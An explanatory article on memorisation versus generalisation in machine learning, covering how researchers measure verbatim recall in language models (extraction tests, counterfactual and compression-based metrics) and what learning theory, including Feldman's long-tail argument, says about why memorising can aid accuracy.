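# Memorisation and generalisation in machine learning: reciting text, imitating style and writing something new

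## What memorisation and generalisation are, and why they may form a spectrum

In machine learning, memorisation is the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what general patterns would supply. A language model that recites a poem word for word has memorised it. A model generalises when it uses patterns learned from its training data to succeed on cases that were not in that data, such as correctly punctuating a sentence nobody has written before. Much of what people ask of language models seems to fall somewhere between the two, though researchers disagree about whether memorisation and generalisation are ends of one scale or separate processes that a model mixes.

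### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this using layers of connected units. The strengths of the connections are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. To write text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on copyright and AI, gives the example of a model trained on many fairy tales. After "once upon a", the model assigns a very high probability to "time". If the training data also include Poe's "The Raven", it assigns a small probability to "midnight".

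The parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the tokens before it, and compares each prediction with the token that follows. The loss measures the error. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next passage.

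This procedure does not separate memorising from generalising. The loss on a line of verse falls if the parameters come to encode that line, and it falls by a smaller amount if they come to encode English grammar.

### Held-out data and overfitting

To tell memorisation from generalisation, developers keep some examples out of training and measure the model's loss on them. A low loss on this held-out data means that the model has found patterns that also apply to new examples. If the loss keeps falling on the training data while it rises on the held-out data, the model is overfitting, which means that it fits its training examples so closely that it predicts new ones worse.

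Suppose a shop's sales records list the item, the buyer and the exact time of each purchase. A model could learn which buyer goes with each time and be right about every past sale, but it would be useless for the next one, because the exact time of a new sale never matches a past one. Textbooks usually illustrate this problem with a curve drawn through scattered points. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that a curve complex enough to pass through every point will probably predict new points worse than a simple curve that only comes close to them.

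Overfitting differs from memorisation, however. A model can store a text exactly and still predict new text well, and the same essay describes cases in which memorising distorts predictions only near the memorised example. Held-out data are also a less reliable test when the training data come from the web, because the same text can appear on many pages. If one page containing a famous poem is kept out of training, other copies of the poem remain in the training data.

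### Rote learning in an early checkers program

The distinction is much older than language models. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, gave a checkers program two learning procedures, one for rote learning and one for what he called generalisation. In both, the program looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces, and chose its move assuming the opponent would reply well.

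Under rote learning, Samuel's program saved positions from its games together with their computed scores. When a later search reached a saved position, the program used the stored score, which came from an earlier search. If both searches looked three moves ahead, the result was equivalent to searching six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that improving the middle game substantially would take at least twenty times as many positions.

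The other procedure adjusted how the program scored positions instead of storing them. After each move, the program changed the weights of 16 features, and from time to time it replaced a feature that contributed little with one from a reserve list of 22. A change made because of one position then affected the score of every position, including those that had not come up before. Samuel tried this because generalisations take up less storage than experiences.

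Even the rote learner generalised a little. Before saving a position, the program rewrote it as if Black were to move, and it could treat some positions and their mirror images as the same, so each entry on the tape also covered boards that had never occurred in play. Samuel did this to save space, but any lookup table begins to generalise once it treats two different cases as the same.

### Four requests about one poem

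Percy Bysshe Shelley's "Ozymandias" is an 1818 sonnet about a ruined statue in a desert. A user might ask a language model to recite it, to name its author, to write a sonnet on another subject in Shelley's style, or to write a poem that doesn't imitate any poet.

A model needs only one text to recite the poem, and it could look up every word there. Other texts still help a little. The poem opens with "I met a traveller from an antique land". A model that has learned English from other texts can predict that the word after "an" begins with a vowel sound, but it needs the poem itself to know that the word is "antique".

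The model also has to recall the author's name, since a general knowledge of English verse would not be enough to work it out for certain. But the fact appears in anthologies, school notes and encyclopedias in many different wordings, and the model has to produce it for a question that may match none of them. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about "Paris is the capital of France". A model has memorised this in the sense that it is a specific piece of information, but the knowledge does not depend on any particular sentence in the training data.

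Suppose the sonnet in Shelley's style is about a railway station. Shelley wrote no such poem, so a model has no original to retrieve, though it could borrow stock phrases and pairs of rhymes. It has to combine the patterns common to Shelley's work with vocabulary about trains and platforms from quite different texts. Some people would say that knowledge of a style is memorised too. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention a writer's style among the things a model could memorise, although in their own argument they use the word only for near-exact copies. If memorisation means information about particular examples, a style that recurs across dozens of poems falls on the side of generalisation.

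The poem modelled on nobody has no specified source. A model could look up materials for it, such as words, metres and familiar images, but it would have to choose and arrange them using patterns from verse and prose in general. But the model could also print an obscure poem from its training data in full, and a reader who did not recognise it would take it for new work.

### Tasks and mechanisms

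Examples like these suggest that memorising is just learning with little generalisation. Every step of training lowers the loss on some text. One change may improve the model's predictions for a single poem, another for everything Shelley wrote, and another for nearly all English. On this view, memorising is the case where the improvement is limited to one text. Cooper and Grimmelmann lean towards this view when they call memorisation "simply a difference in degree" from the other things a model learns about its training data.

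The intuition can be read as a claim about tasks or a claim about mechanisms, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. The claim about tasks concerns how far the right answer lies from anything in the training data, which anyone with access to those data could in principle check without examining the model's weights. The claim about mechanisms is that recitation and invention come from the same kind of computation inside the model.

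A model could answer 7 × 8 by retrieving a line of the multiplication table or by calculating. The output would be 56 either way, so the answer alone doesn't show which method the model used. Two entirely separate mechanisms, mixed in different proportions from one task to the next, would produce a gradual change in behaviour across tasks. Such a change therefore doesn't establish that the mechanisms themselves form a spectrum.

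François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a task-based scale of generalisation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The lowest level is for systems that do not generalise, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, as when an image classifier recognises cats in photographs from outside its training set. Broad generalisation covers a wide family of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would qualify. Extreme generalisation extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The scale applies to whole systems, not single answers, so a system capable of broad generalisation may still recite "Ozymandias". Chollet also warned that enough training data can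 give a system high skill at a task and so hide how little it generalises.

### Three views of what happens inside

Merullo and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire argue that tasks lie on a spectrum from reciting long passages verbatim to reasoning from scratch. Factual recall and arithmetic fall in between. Arithmetic requires new results, but a model may remember the rules that produce them. The researchers apply this claim to a model's internal mechanisms as well as to tasks, and they tested it by removing parts of a model's weights. If they are right, tasks that look intermediate from the outside should also be intermediate in the mechanisms they use, and factual recall should rely more on the weights used for recitation than logical reasoning does.

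Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, rejects the continuum. He describes two competing modes within one model, a generalising mode that applies abstract rules and a memorising mode that works like a lookup table. He argues mainly from grokking, a pattern seen in networks trained on algorithmic tasks. Such a network first memorises its training examples, reaching perfect accuracy on them but failing on unseen ones. After much more training, its accuracy on unseen examples suddenly rises. Zhang infers that memorisation and generalisation are distinct solutions that the same network can reach.

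Grokking is weak evidence about how language models learn, because a network that learns a single algorithmic task either has the rule or lacks it, whereas a language model learns many regularities at different times. Zhang's own formal definitions also allow for degrees. He defines generalisation as an internal representation that keeps what matters for the prediction and discards the rest of the input, and memorisation as a failure to discard. A representation can discard some of the irrelevant detail and keep the rest, so the two-mode view would hold only if models in practice clustered near the extremes or switched between them.

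The third view is that models recombine stored pieces. Its best-known image comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. In a 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that has lost the exact wording and fills the gaps with plausible approximations. Chiang argued that the rewording can look like understanding to a reader. He also granted that the best way to compress a million worked sums would be to derive the rules of arithmetic, and at that point compression is hard to distinguish from generalisation.

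Both texts concern systems that newer ones have long since replaced. Later models have succeeded at novel tasks near the limits of human ability, which Merullo and colleagues regard as strong evidence that memorisation in the strict sense doesn't explain everything models do. The hypothesis that models recombine pieces of their training data is more flexible, and its meaning depends on the size of the pieces. Every human author recombines single words, but if the pieces are phrases, lines or whole solutions, researchers can search the training data for them. Copied pieces can still be hard to detect. In an example discussed by Cooper and Grimmelmann, a user had an image generator draw Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, a scene that no training picture contained. Cooper and Grimmelmann count the result as generalisation, but they allow that the helmet alone might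 be a near-exact copy of one in the training data, which a comparison of whole images would not detect.

### Memorisation, regurgitation and extraction

All three views concern the inside of a model, while researchers mostly observe its outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. They define memorisation more narrowly than the definition given at the start. In their sense, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece from the model. Regurgitation occurs when the model's output contains such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it, as when a user asks for a new poem and receives an old one. Extraction is regurgitation that the user causes on purpose. A user might attempt it by typing the opening of "Ozymandias" to see whether the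 model produces the rest.

Memorisation happens during training, and the other two happen when the model produces text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes memorisation as a fact about the model and the other two as facts about its outputs, and adds that not all memorised data can be extracted. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect comparison. Its database holds complete scans, but Google permanently withholds one page in ten from the snippets it shows searchers.

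A model can produce a matching text without having memorised it. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series, and it did. They then gave it a newly written parody about a diner and its spices, and it repeated that equally well, so repeating the real monologue was no evidence of memorisation. The economist Tyler Cowen took this idea to an extreme when he mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and translate the measurements suitably, you can find that day's lead article in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the article would come from the instructions for measuring and translating. But when ChatGPT continues a *Times* article beyond the end of the prompt, the additional words must come from the model's parameters.

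Extracting a text from a model can therefore prove that the model memorised it, provided that the match is too long to be chance and the text was not in the prompt. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model did not memorise the text, because a different prompt or a method not yet invented may still extract it.

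## Ways to measure memorisation

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. The test takes little compute, but a model can also complete a predictable passage that it has never seen. Several other measures therefore subtract what the model could have predicted without having seen the passage, and they differ mainly in how they estimate that amount.

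### Completing a passage from the training data

The standard test is called discoverable extraction. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, and prompts the model with the prefix. The model then generates as many tokens as the suffix contains, and the passage counts as extracted if they all match the suffix.

Most versions of the test use greedy sampling, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The same prompt then always gives the same output, so the result for each passage is a yes or a no. Many deployed models pick tokens partly at random, and a user can try the same prompt many times. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes or no with a probability.

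The calculation starts with the probability p that the model, given the prefix, produces the whole suffix in a single try. This is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each computed from the prefix and the suffix tokens before it. The probability that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.01 and a user tries 100 times, the chance of extracting the passage at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

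Greedy sampling can miss passages that a persistent user would extract. In an example from Pythia 12B, an openly released model, the most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The correct 37th token was the second most probable, so the greedy output departed from the passage there and never returned to it. When Hayes and colleagues sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, a single try had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire suffix. At that rate a user would need about six tries on average, and 14 tries for a 90% chance of success.

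The greedy test can also overstate how likely a user is to extract memorised text. Suppose a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens in a suffix a probability of 0.9. Greedy sampling produces the suffix every time, but random sampling would produce all of it in only about one try in 200, since 0.9^50 is roughly 0.005.

Both errors appeared when Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. Greedy sampling extracted 1.3% of the passages from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. But when a passage counted only if its extraction was 99.9% certain, repeated sampling needed more than 169 tries to reach the greedy rate. The choice of test also changed which model appeared to have memorised more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model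 of similar size trained on the same data, but a lower rate under repeated sampling.

With enough tries, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that the model had not seen. Within 500,000 tries, 0.3% of these passages had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. The comparison is imperfect because spam may be harder to predict than office email, but memorisation probably explains much of the more than tenfold gap.

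The team also defined a version that accepts near-copies, meaning any output within a chosen distance of the true suffix. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has about 2.5 million variants that differ from it in a single token. The basic calculation is easier to apply to other kinds of model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in a passage over a series of steps, multiplying together the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model recovers that token.

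### Comparing models trained with and without a text

None of these versions shows whether the model needed to see the passage in order to complete it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, addressed this by comparing models that had trained on a document with models that had not. They defined the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as

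mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that include x − average of M(A(S′), x) over training sets S′ that exclude x

Here A is the training procedure, A(S) is the model it produces from the set S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. Zhang and colleagues used accuracy for M, the share of tokens in x for which the model's most probable token is correct. The definition also works with loss, but the subtraction must be reversed because a lower loss is better.

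Counterfactual memorisation can be measured as the amount by which training on a page lowers a model's loss on that page, in bits per token. In this example with invented numbers, the first of two pages lists random identifiers, and each token is one of 16 equally likely characters. A model that has never seen the page cannot do better than 4 bits per token, however much other text it has learned from. If training on the page lowers the loss to 0.5, the score is 3.5. The second page repeats the word "the" a thousand times. A model that has not seen it soon picks up the repetition and averages 0.02 bits per token. Training on the page might lower this to 0.01, for a score of 0.01. More training could not raise the score above 0.02, because loss cannot fall below zero.

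Measuring memorisation directly would require training two models for every document, one with it and one without, and random variation between training runs would obscure the difference. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the rest, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document.

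In a collection of news articles, unusual text scored highest, such as a report entirely in capital letters (0.65 on the accuracy scale) and a recipe (0.58). A story about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Articles about stock options written from a fixed template scored about 0.04, because a model trained without one of them had still seen many like it. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). In the prefix test, repetition instead makes extraction more likely.

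A low score can therefore mean that the document is easy to predict or that the training data contains other copies of it. It can also mean that the document is so difficult that even the models trained on it failed to learn it, which happened with badly formatted text. Averaging accuracy over a whole document can also hide memorisation. If a model has memorised only a ten-token phone number in a 1,000-token letter, its accuracy on the letter rises by at most one percentage point.

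The models in this study had about 112 million parameters and went through their training data 60 times, so the scores are weak evidence of how much a large modern model memorises. Repeating the procedure at that scale would take far too much computation. The definition is still a standard reference, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it and looks for a way to make the same distinction with less computation.

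### Removing more than one document

The low counterfactual memorisation scores of duplicated texts conflict with the view that recitation is the clearest case of memorisation. Because so many web pages contain "Ozymandias", each copy would score near zero, although the model could recite the poem perfectly.

Removing all the copies would remedy this, and it suggests a more general definition. A researcher could choose a rule, remove every document that fits it, retrain the model and measure how much worse it predicts the removed text. The rule might pick out a single page, all pages that share a long run of words, or all pages on some subject, however they are worded. The table shows invented losses for "Ozymandias" under a series of such rules, each of which removes the documents covered by the rules above it and some further ones.

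| Documents removed | What the rule has to recognise | Loss on the poem (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.1 |
| One web page with the poem | One address | 0.1 |
| All copies and near-copies | A run of matching words | 5.0 |
| All of Shelley's other works | The author | 5.2 |
| Everything about ruins and fallen rulers | The subject, in any wording | 5.4 |

Most of the increase comes from removing the copies of the poem. A program could find them by matching strings, without any grasp of poetry, and the model can no longer recite the poem once they are gone, so this part of the increase reflects memorisation. Removing Shelley's other works adds another 0.2 bits in the example, because the model had been using his habits of vocabulary and rhythm. The model would also become worse at writing a new sonnet in his style, though the table does not measure that. The last rule removes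 pages on a related subject that may not share a single phrase with the poem. A program applying this rule would have to generalise, because it would need to recognise the subject across many different wordings. At that step, the model loses what it had learned by generalising.

On this definition, a model has memorised a set of texts if a very simple rule can select them and removing them from the training data ruins the model's predictions of them. As the rule needed to select the texts becomes more abstract, memorisation gradually becomes generalisation. This defines the spectrum from the introduction more exactly, with style somewhere in the middle.

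The definition needs a limit on how much a rule may remove. "Remove every document that contains the word 'the'" is a very simple rule, but it would delete nearly all English prose, and the resulting collapse in the model's performance would not show that it had memorised those documents. A rule that deletes everything except the first document has the same problem. How to measure a rule's simplicity is also unclear. Selecting Shelley's works is trivial if every document has an author label, but difficult if a program has to recognise them from the text alone.

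### The best prediction without the text

In *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) keep the comparison with a model that had not seen the text but make it at a different moment. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a paragraph of German by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from context, so that speaker's recitation depends less on memory. A measure of memorisation should allow for the best guesses a model could make without studying the text.

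Ghosh and colleagues train one model with a string and another without it. They record the losses after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. The model trained without the string usually gets better at predicting it for a while, as it learns the language, and then worse as it overfits. Its lowest loss at any epoch becomes the baseline. The contextual memorisation of the string is

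(lowest loss without the string − current loss with the string) ÷ lowest loss without the string

and it is zero for as long as the current loss is above the baseline.

For example, suppose that the loss without the string falls to 1.0 at epoch 6 and rises to 1.5 by epoch 20, while the loss with the string is 0.5 at epoch 20. Contextual memorisation at epoch 20 is (1.0 − 0.5) ÷ 1.0, or 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues' version of counterfactual memorisation compares the two models at the same epoch and gives (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. This score is higher because the model trained without the string has overfitted to other data. Contextual memorisation is never higher than the counterfactual score, and it never starts earlier in training.

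Ghosh and colleagues compared the measures by training 18 models on strings from artificial languages with known grammars. They included a third measure, which counts a string as memorised once its loss falls below a fixed threshold. In one experiment, they followed three strings of different frequency. Under the fixed threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string first and the rarest last, while the other two measures gave the reverse order. With more training data, memorisation increased according to the fixed threshold and decreased according to the other two. The model was predicting all the strings better, including those it had never seen, so the loss on more strings fell below the threshold, but its success on a string depended less on having trained on that string.

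### Memorisation in bits

Both comparisons require retraining, which someone with only a finished model cannot do. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the retrained model with a reference model and expresses the result in bits.

Their method relies on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability P, a program can use the model to store that text in about −log₂ P bits, which equals the sum of the losses on its tokens. A text that the model predicts well takes up little space. Morris and colleagues ask how much space the trained model saves beyond what a reference model, standing in for general knowledge of the language, would save by itself:

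unintended memorisation of x = −log₂ P_ref(x) − (−log₂ max[P_ref(x), P_model(x)])

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the text with the reference model alone, and the second is the number needed with both models. The formula takes the maximum because someone with both models would use whichever predicted the text better. If the reference model predicts the text at least as well as the trained one, the score is zero. Morris and colleagues count the rest of the trained model's information about the text as generalisation.

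Their main example is a training text that asks for 2^100 and gives the 31-digit answer. If the digits were random, they would take about 103 bits to store. Suppose that a reference model good at arithmetic needs only 1 bit and the trained model needs 0.2. The unintended memorisation is 0.8 bits, even though the trained model gets the answer right almost every time. A random ten-digit phone number would take the reference model about 33 bits. If the trained model had seen the number and needed 1 bit, the score would be 32. (Only the 31-digit answer comes from Morris and colleagues; the bit counts for the models are invented.)

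Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits, based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so they estimate it from the models' probabilities. If the texts in a training set are independent samples, their scores can be added to give a lower bound on what the model has memorised about the whole set. They applied this to random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

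For random strings, the true probabilities are known and can serve as the reference, but real text requires another model as the reference, and the score depends on which one is used. Morris and colleagues used either a model of the same size trained on their full dataset or a stronger one that predicted the test text best. The data used to train these reference models included the measured model's training texts, so they may have memorised some of those texts. Subtracting the reference would then remove some memorisation along with the generalisation. Morris and colleagues point out that counterfactual memorisation is a case of the same idea, with a model trained without the document as the reference.

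### Short prompts for long texts

*Rethinking LLM memorization* (Schwarzschild, 2024) describes another measure based on compression, the adversarial compression ratio, developed partly for use in copyright cases. A search program looks for the shortest prompt that makes the model output a given text exactly under greedy sampling. The ratio is the number of tokens in the text divided by the number in the prompt. If a 5-token prompt produces a 30-token quotation, the ratio is 6. The paper counts a training text as memorised when the ratio is above 1, on the grounds that the extra information must be stored in the model's weights.

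This rule excludes cases like the repeated *Star Trek* monologue, since a prompt that contains the whole text is longer than the text. In the researchers' tests, famous quotations had high ratios, sentences from Wikipedia had lower ones, and random sequences and news articles published after the models' training did not compress.

However, the ratio also counts text that a model can produce by generalising. Schwarzschild gives the example of the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which produces a long output from a few tokens even if the model has not memorised that list. He treats such cases as a grey area outside the measure's purpose, which mainly concerns creative works. A stricter threshold would help. General-purpose compression programs such as gzip also shrink repetitive text, so one could require the model to beat gzip's ratio for the same text.

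### One string under each measure

Ghosh and colleagues discuss a list of consecutive dates, from 22 to 29 July 2014, that earlier researchers had reported as memorised by a Pythia model with one billion parameters. Given the first part of the list, the model produced the rest without an error, and so did OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different collection of text. The first result in the table is a measurement. The others follow from the definitions, assuming a model can continue the dates without having seen that list.

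| Measure | Form of the result | Result for the list of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix test with greedy sampling | Yes or no | Memorised |
| Prefix test with repeated sampling | Probability, or yes or no at a chosen cut-off | Probably high |
| Counterfactual memorisation | Graded | Near zero |
| Contextual memorisation | Graded, from 0 to 1 | Near zero |
| Unintended memorisation | Graded, in bits | Near zero |
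| Adversarial compression ratio | Graded, or yes or no at a chosen cut-off | Probably above 1, so memorised |

The measures that subtract a baseline give the more sensible result for a calendar list, because anyone who knows the calendar can continue it. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the prefix test has led researchers to overstate memorisation in general. They gave OLMo-1B 10,000 strings that the Pythia model had reportedly memorised, and it completed 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy.

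But some of those strings are not predictable. One is the standard notice for the Mozilla Public License, which programmers paste at the top of their files, and both models completed it with 97% accuracy. Knowing English would not be enough to produce the exact wording, so OLMo-1B had probably memorised the notice from its own training data. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such overlap in training data, and they treat OLMo-1B's accuracy only as an upper limit on what a model could predict from context.

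"Ozymandias" would cause the same problem. A reference model trained on a large part of the web would have memorised the poem, so a model that recites it perfectly would score close to zero bits of unintended memorisation. The prefix test would correctly classify the poem as memorised. A measure that subtracts a baseline would give the same answer only if the reference model were trained without any copy of the poem, and a researcher would first have to find all the copies.

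## What learning theory says about memorising and generalising

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when success on training examples guarantees success on new ones. In its classical results, the ability to memorise is an obstacle to such a guarantee. Experiments in the 2010s showed that these results explain little about why neural networks generalise. Later theorems showed that, on some kinds of data, a learner has to memorise to be accurate.

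### Classical bounds and random labels

A classical analysis starts with the collection of rules a learner can choose from, such as all the straight lines that separate two classes of points on a page. The collection's VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines have a VC dimension of three, because a line can split the corners of a triangle into any two groups, but any four points can be grouped in some way that no line can separate. For example, no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

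If the VC dimension is d and there are n training examples, the error rate on new examples is very unlikely to exceed the training error by more than roughly √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For straight lines and 10,000 examples, this bound is under two percentage points. If the rules can fit any labels on all n examples, d is at least n and the bound is 100 percentage points or more, which guarantees nothing. Fitting the real labels is then no evidence that the learner has found a pattern, because it could have fitted any others.

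In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether successful image classifiers can fit arbitrary labels. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a class chosen at random. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network scored 100% on training images and 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

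A bound that depends only on the network and the number of examples has to hold for both true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points, so no such bound can be smaller than that, and it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the puzzle, a network limited to simple rules would have failed to fit the random labels. The classical bounds are still correct, but they are too loose to be useful here.

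The usual explanation was regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage complicated solutions, for instance by penalising large weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the CIFAR10 network scored 89.05% on test images with two such techniques and 85.75% without them. Regularisation helped, but the network generalised well without it. It also did not reliably prevent memorisation, since the ImageNet network fitted about 90% of the random labels even with regularisation.

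The team then randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So in a single training run, a network learned the remaining pattern and also memorised the exceptions. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* offers a partial explanation. The network learns the shared pattern faster because many examples push the weights towards it, while each random label pushes them only towards fitting its own example.

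Fitting random labels can even teach a network something general. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training networks on random labels first sometimes helped them learn a later task, but hindered them under other conditions.

### Benign overfitting

A model can fit noise exactly and still predict well if the noise affects only its predictions for the training examples. Suppose a model of house prices has one weight for floor area and a separate weight for every address. It could use floor area to predict the general level of prices and store the remaining error for each sale in the weight for that address, so that it matches every past sale exactly. It has no stored correction for a house at a new address, so it predicts the price from floor area alone and the memorised noise doesn't affect the prediction.

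Researchers call this benign overfitting. Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that it can occur in linear regression when a model has far more features than examples. The model then spreads the noise thinly over many features that hardly affect new predictions, much like the address weights. Related theory explains double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models grow. The proofs cover linear models and some close relatives, whose features are fixed in advance, and do not carry over directly to deep networks, which learn their own features.

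Benign overfitting also does not explain why a network would memorise at all. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, pointed out that methods that do not fit the noise do just as well or better on the problems in these proofs. The house-price model would predict new sales just as well without the address weights.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman argued that memorising can be necessary when data have a long tail, meaning that a large share of examples belong to kinds that are individually rare. Photographs of birds show many species in many poses and settings, and a white peacock may appear only once in a large collection. His argument has four steps:

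1. A learner often cannot predict the label of a rare kind until it has seen an example of that kind.
2. In a long-tailed training set, many kinds appear exactly once. To get new cases of such a kind right, the learner has to take its label from that one example.
3. Some single examples are useless because they are freak cases or mislabelled. From one example, the learner cannot tell whether its kind will turn up again.
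4. The useful single examples together matter enough that the learner does best to fit all of them, including the useless ones.

For example, suppose a program sorts bird photographs into ten equally common families. Common kinds make up 45% of photographs, 5,000 rare kinds each make up one photograph in 10,000, and the remaining 5% are freak cases that never recur. A training set of 10,000 photographs then contains about 1,839 rare kinds exactly once and 500 freak cases. Assume that one example is enough for the learner to recognise its kind, and that otherwise it guesses and is right 10% of the time. The table compares a learner that fits the single examples with one that does not.

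| Kind of photograph | Share of new photographs | Accuracy if the learner fits single examples | Accuracy if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common kinds | 45.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rare kinds with two or more training examples | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Rare kinds with one training example | 18.4% | 100% | 10% |
| Rare kinds with no training example | 18.4% | 10% | 10% |
| Freak cases | 5.0% | 10% | 10% |
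| All photographs | 100% | 79% | 62% |

A learner that does not memorise is about 17 percentage points less accurate on new photographs than one that does. Classical theory would nevertheless treat the large gap between the memorising learner's training accuracy (100%) and test accuracy (79%) as a sign of overfitting.

Feldman's theorem gives the cost in general:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × number of single examples the learner gets wrong

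Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared once in training. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, then τ₁ is the average of α²(1 − α)^(n−1) divided by the average of α(1 − α)^(n−1). In the bird example, 1,839 of the 2,339 single examples come from kinds with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the others never recur, so τ₁ is about 0.79 in 10,000. The learner that does not fit single examples gets about 2,105 of them wrong, and multiplying that number by τ₁ gives the 17 points again.

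Feldman's calculation uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind of example is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. On a ten-class problem where the best learner is wrong about 15% of the time, a learner that does not fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

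The theorem holds for every learning algorithm, so it covers trained neural networks, but only if the data meet its conditions. The labels of rare kinds must be hard to infer from other examples, and learning one example must improve predictions for others of its kind. The argument does not apply to a mislabelled photograph of a common kind, because the learner can infer the right label from the other photographs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

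### Does memorising help real image classifiers?

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They measured the counterfactual memorisation of each training image's label by training 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, which means that training on the image raised the model's chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed somewhat more to test accuracy than average, although they included outliers and mislabelled pictures.

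Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, covering 2.92% of its test images, and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, covering 8.88%. Most of these test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. When they retrained on CIFAR-100 without the roughly 1,000 training images in the pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for almost the entire overall drop.

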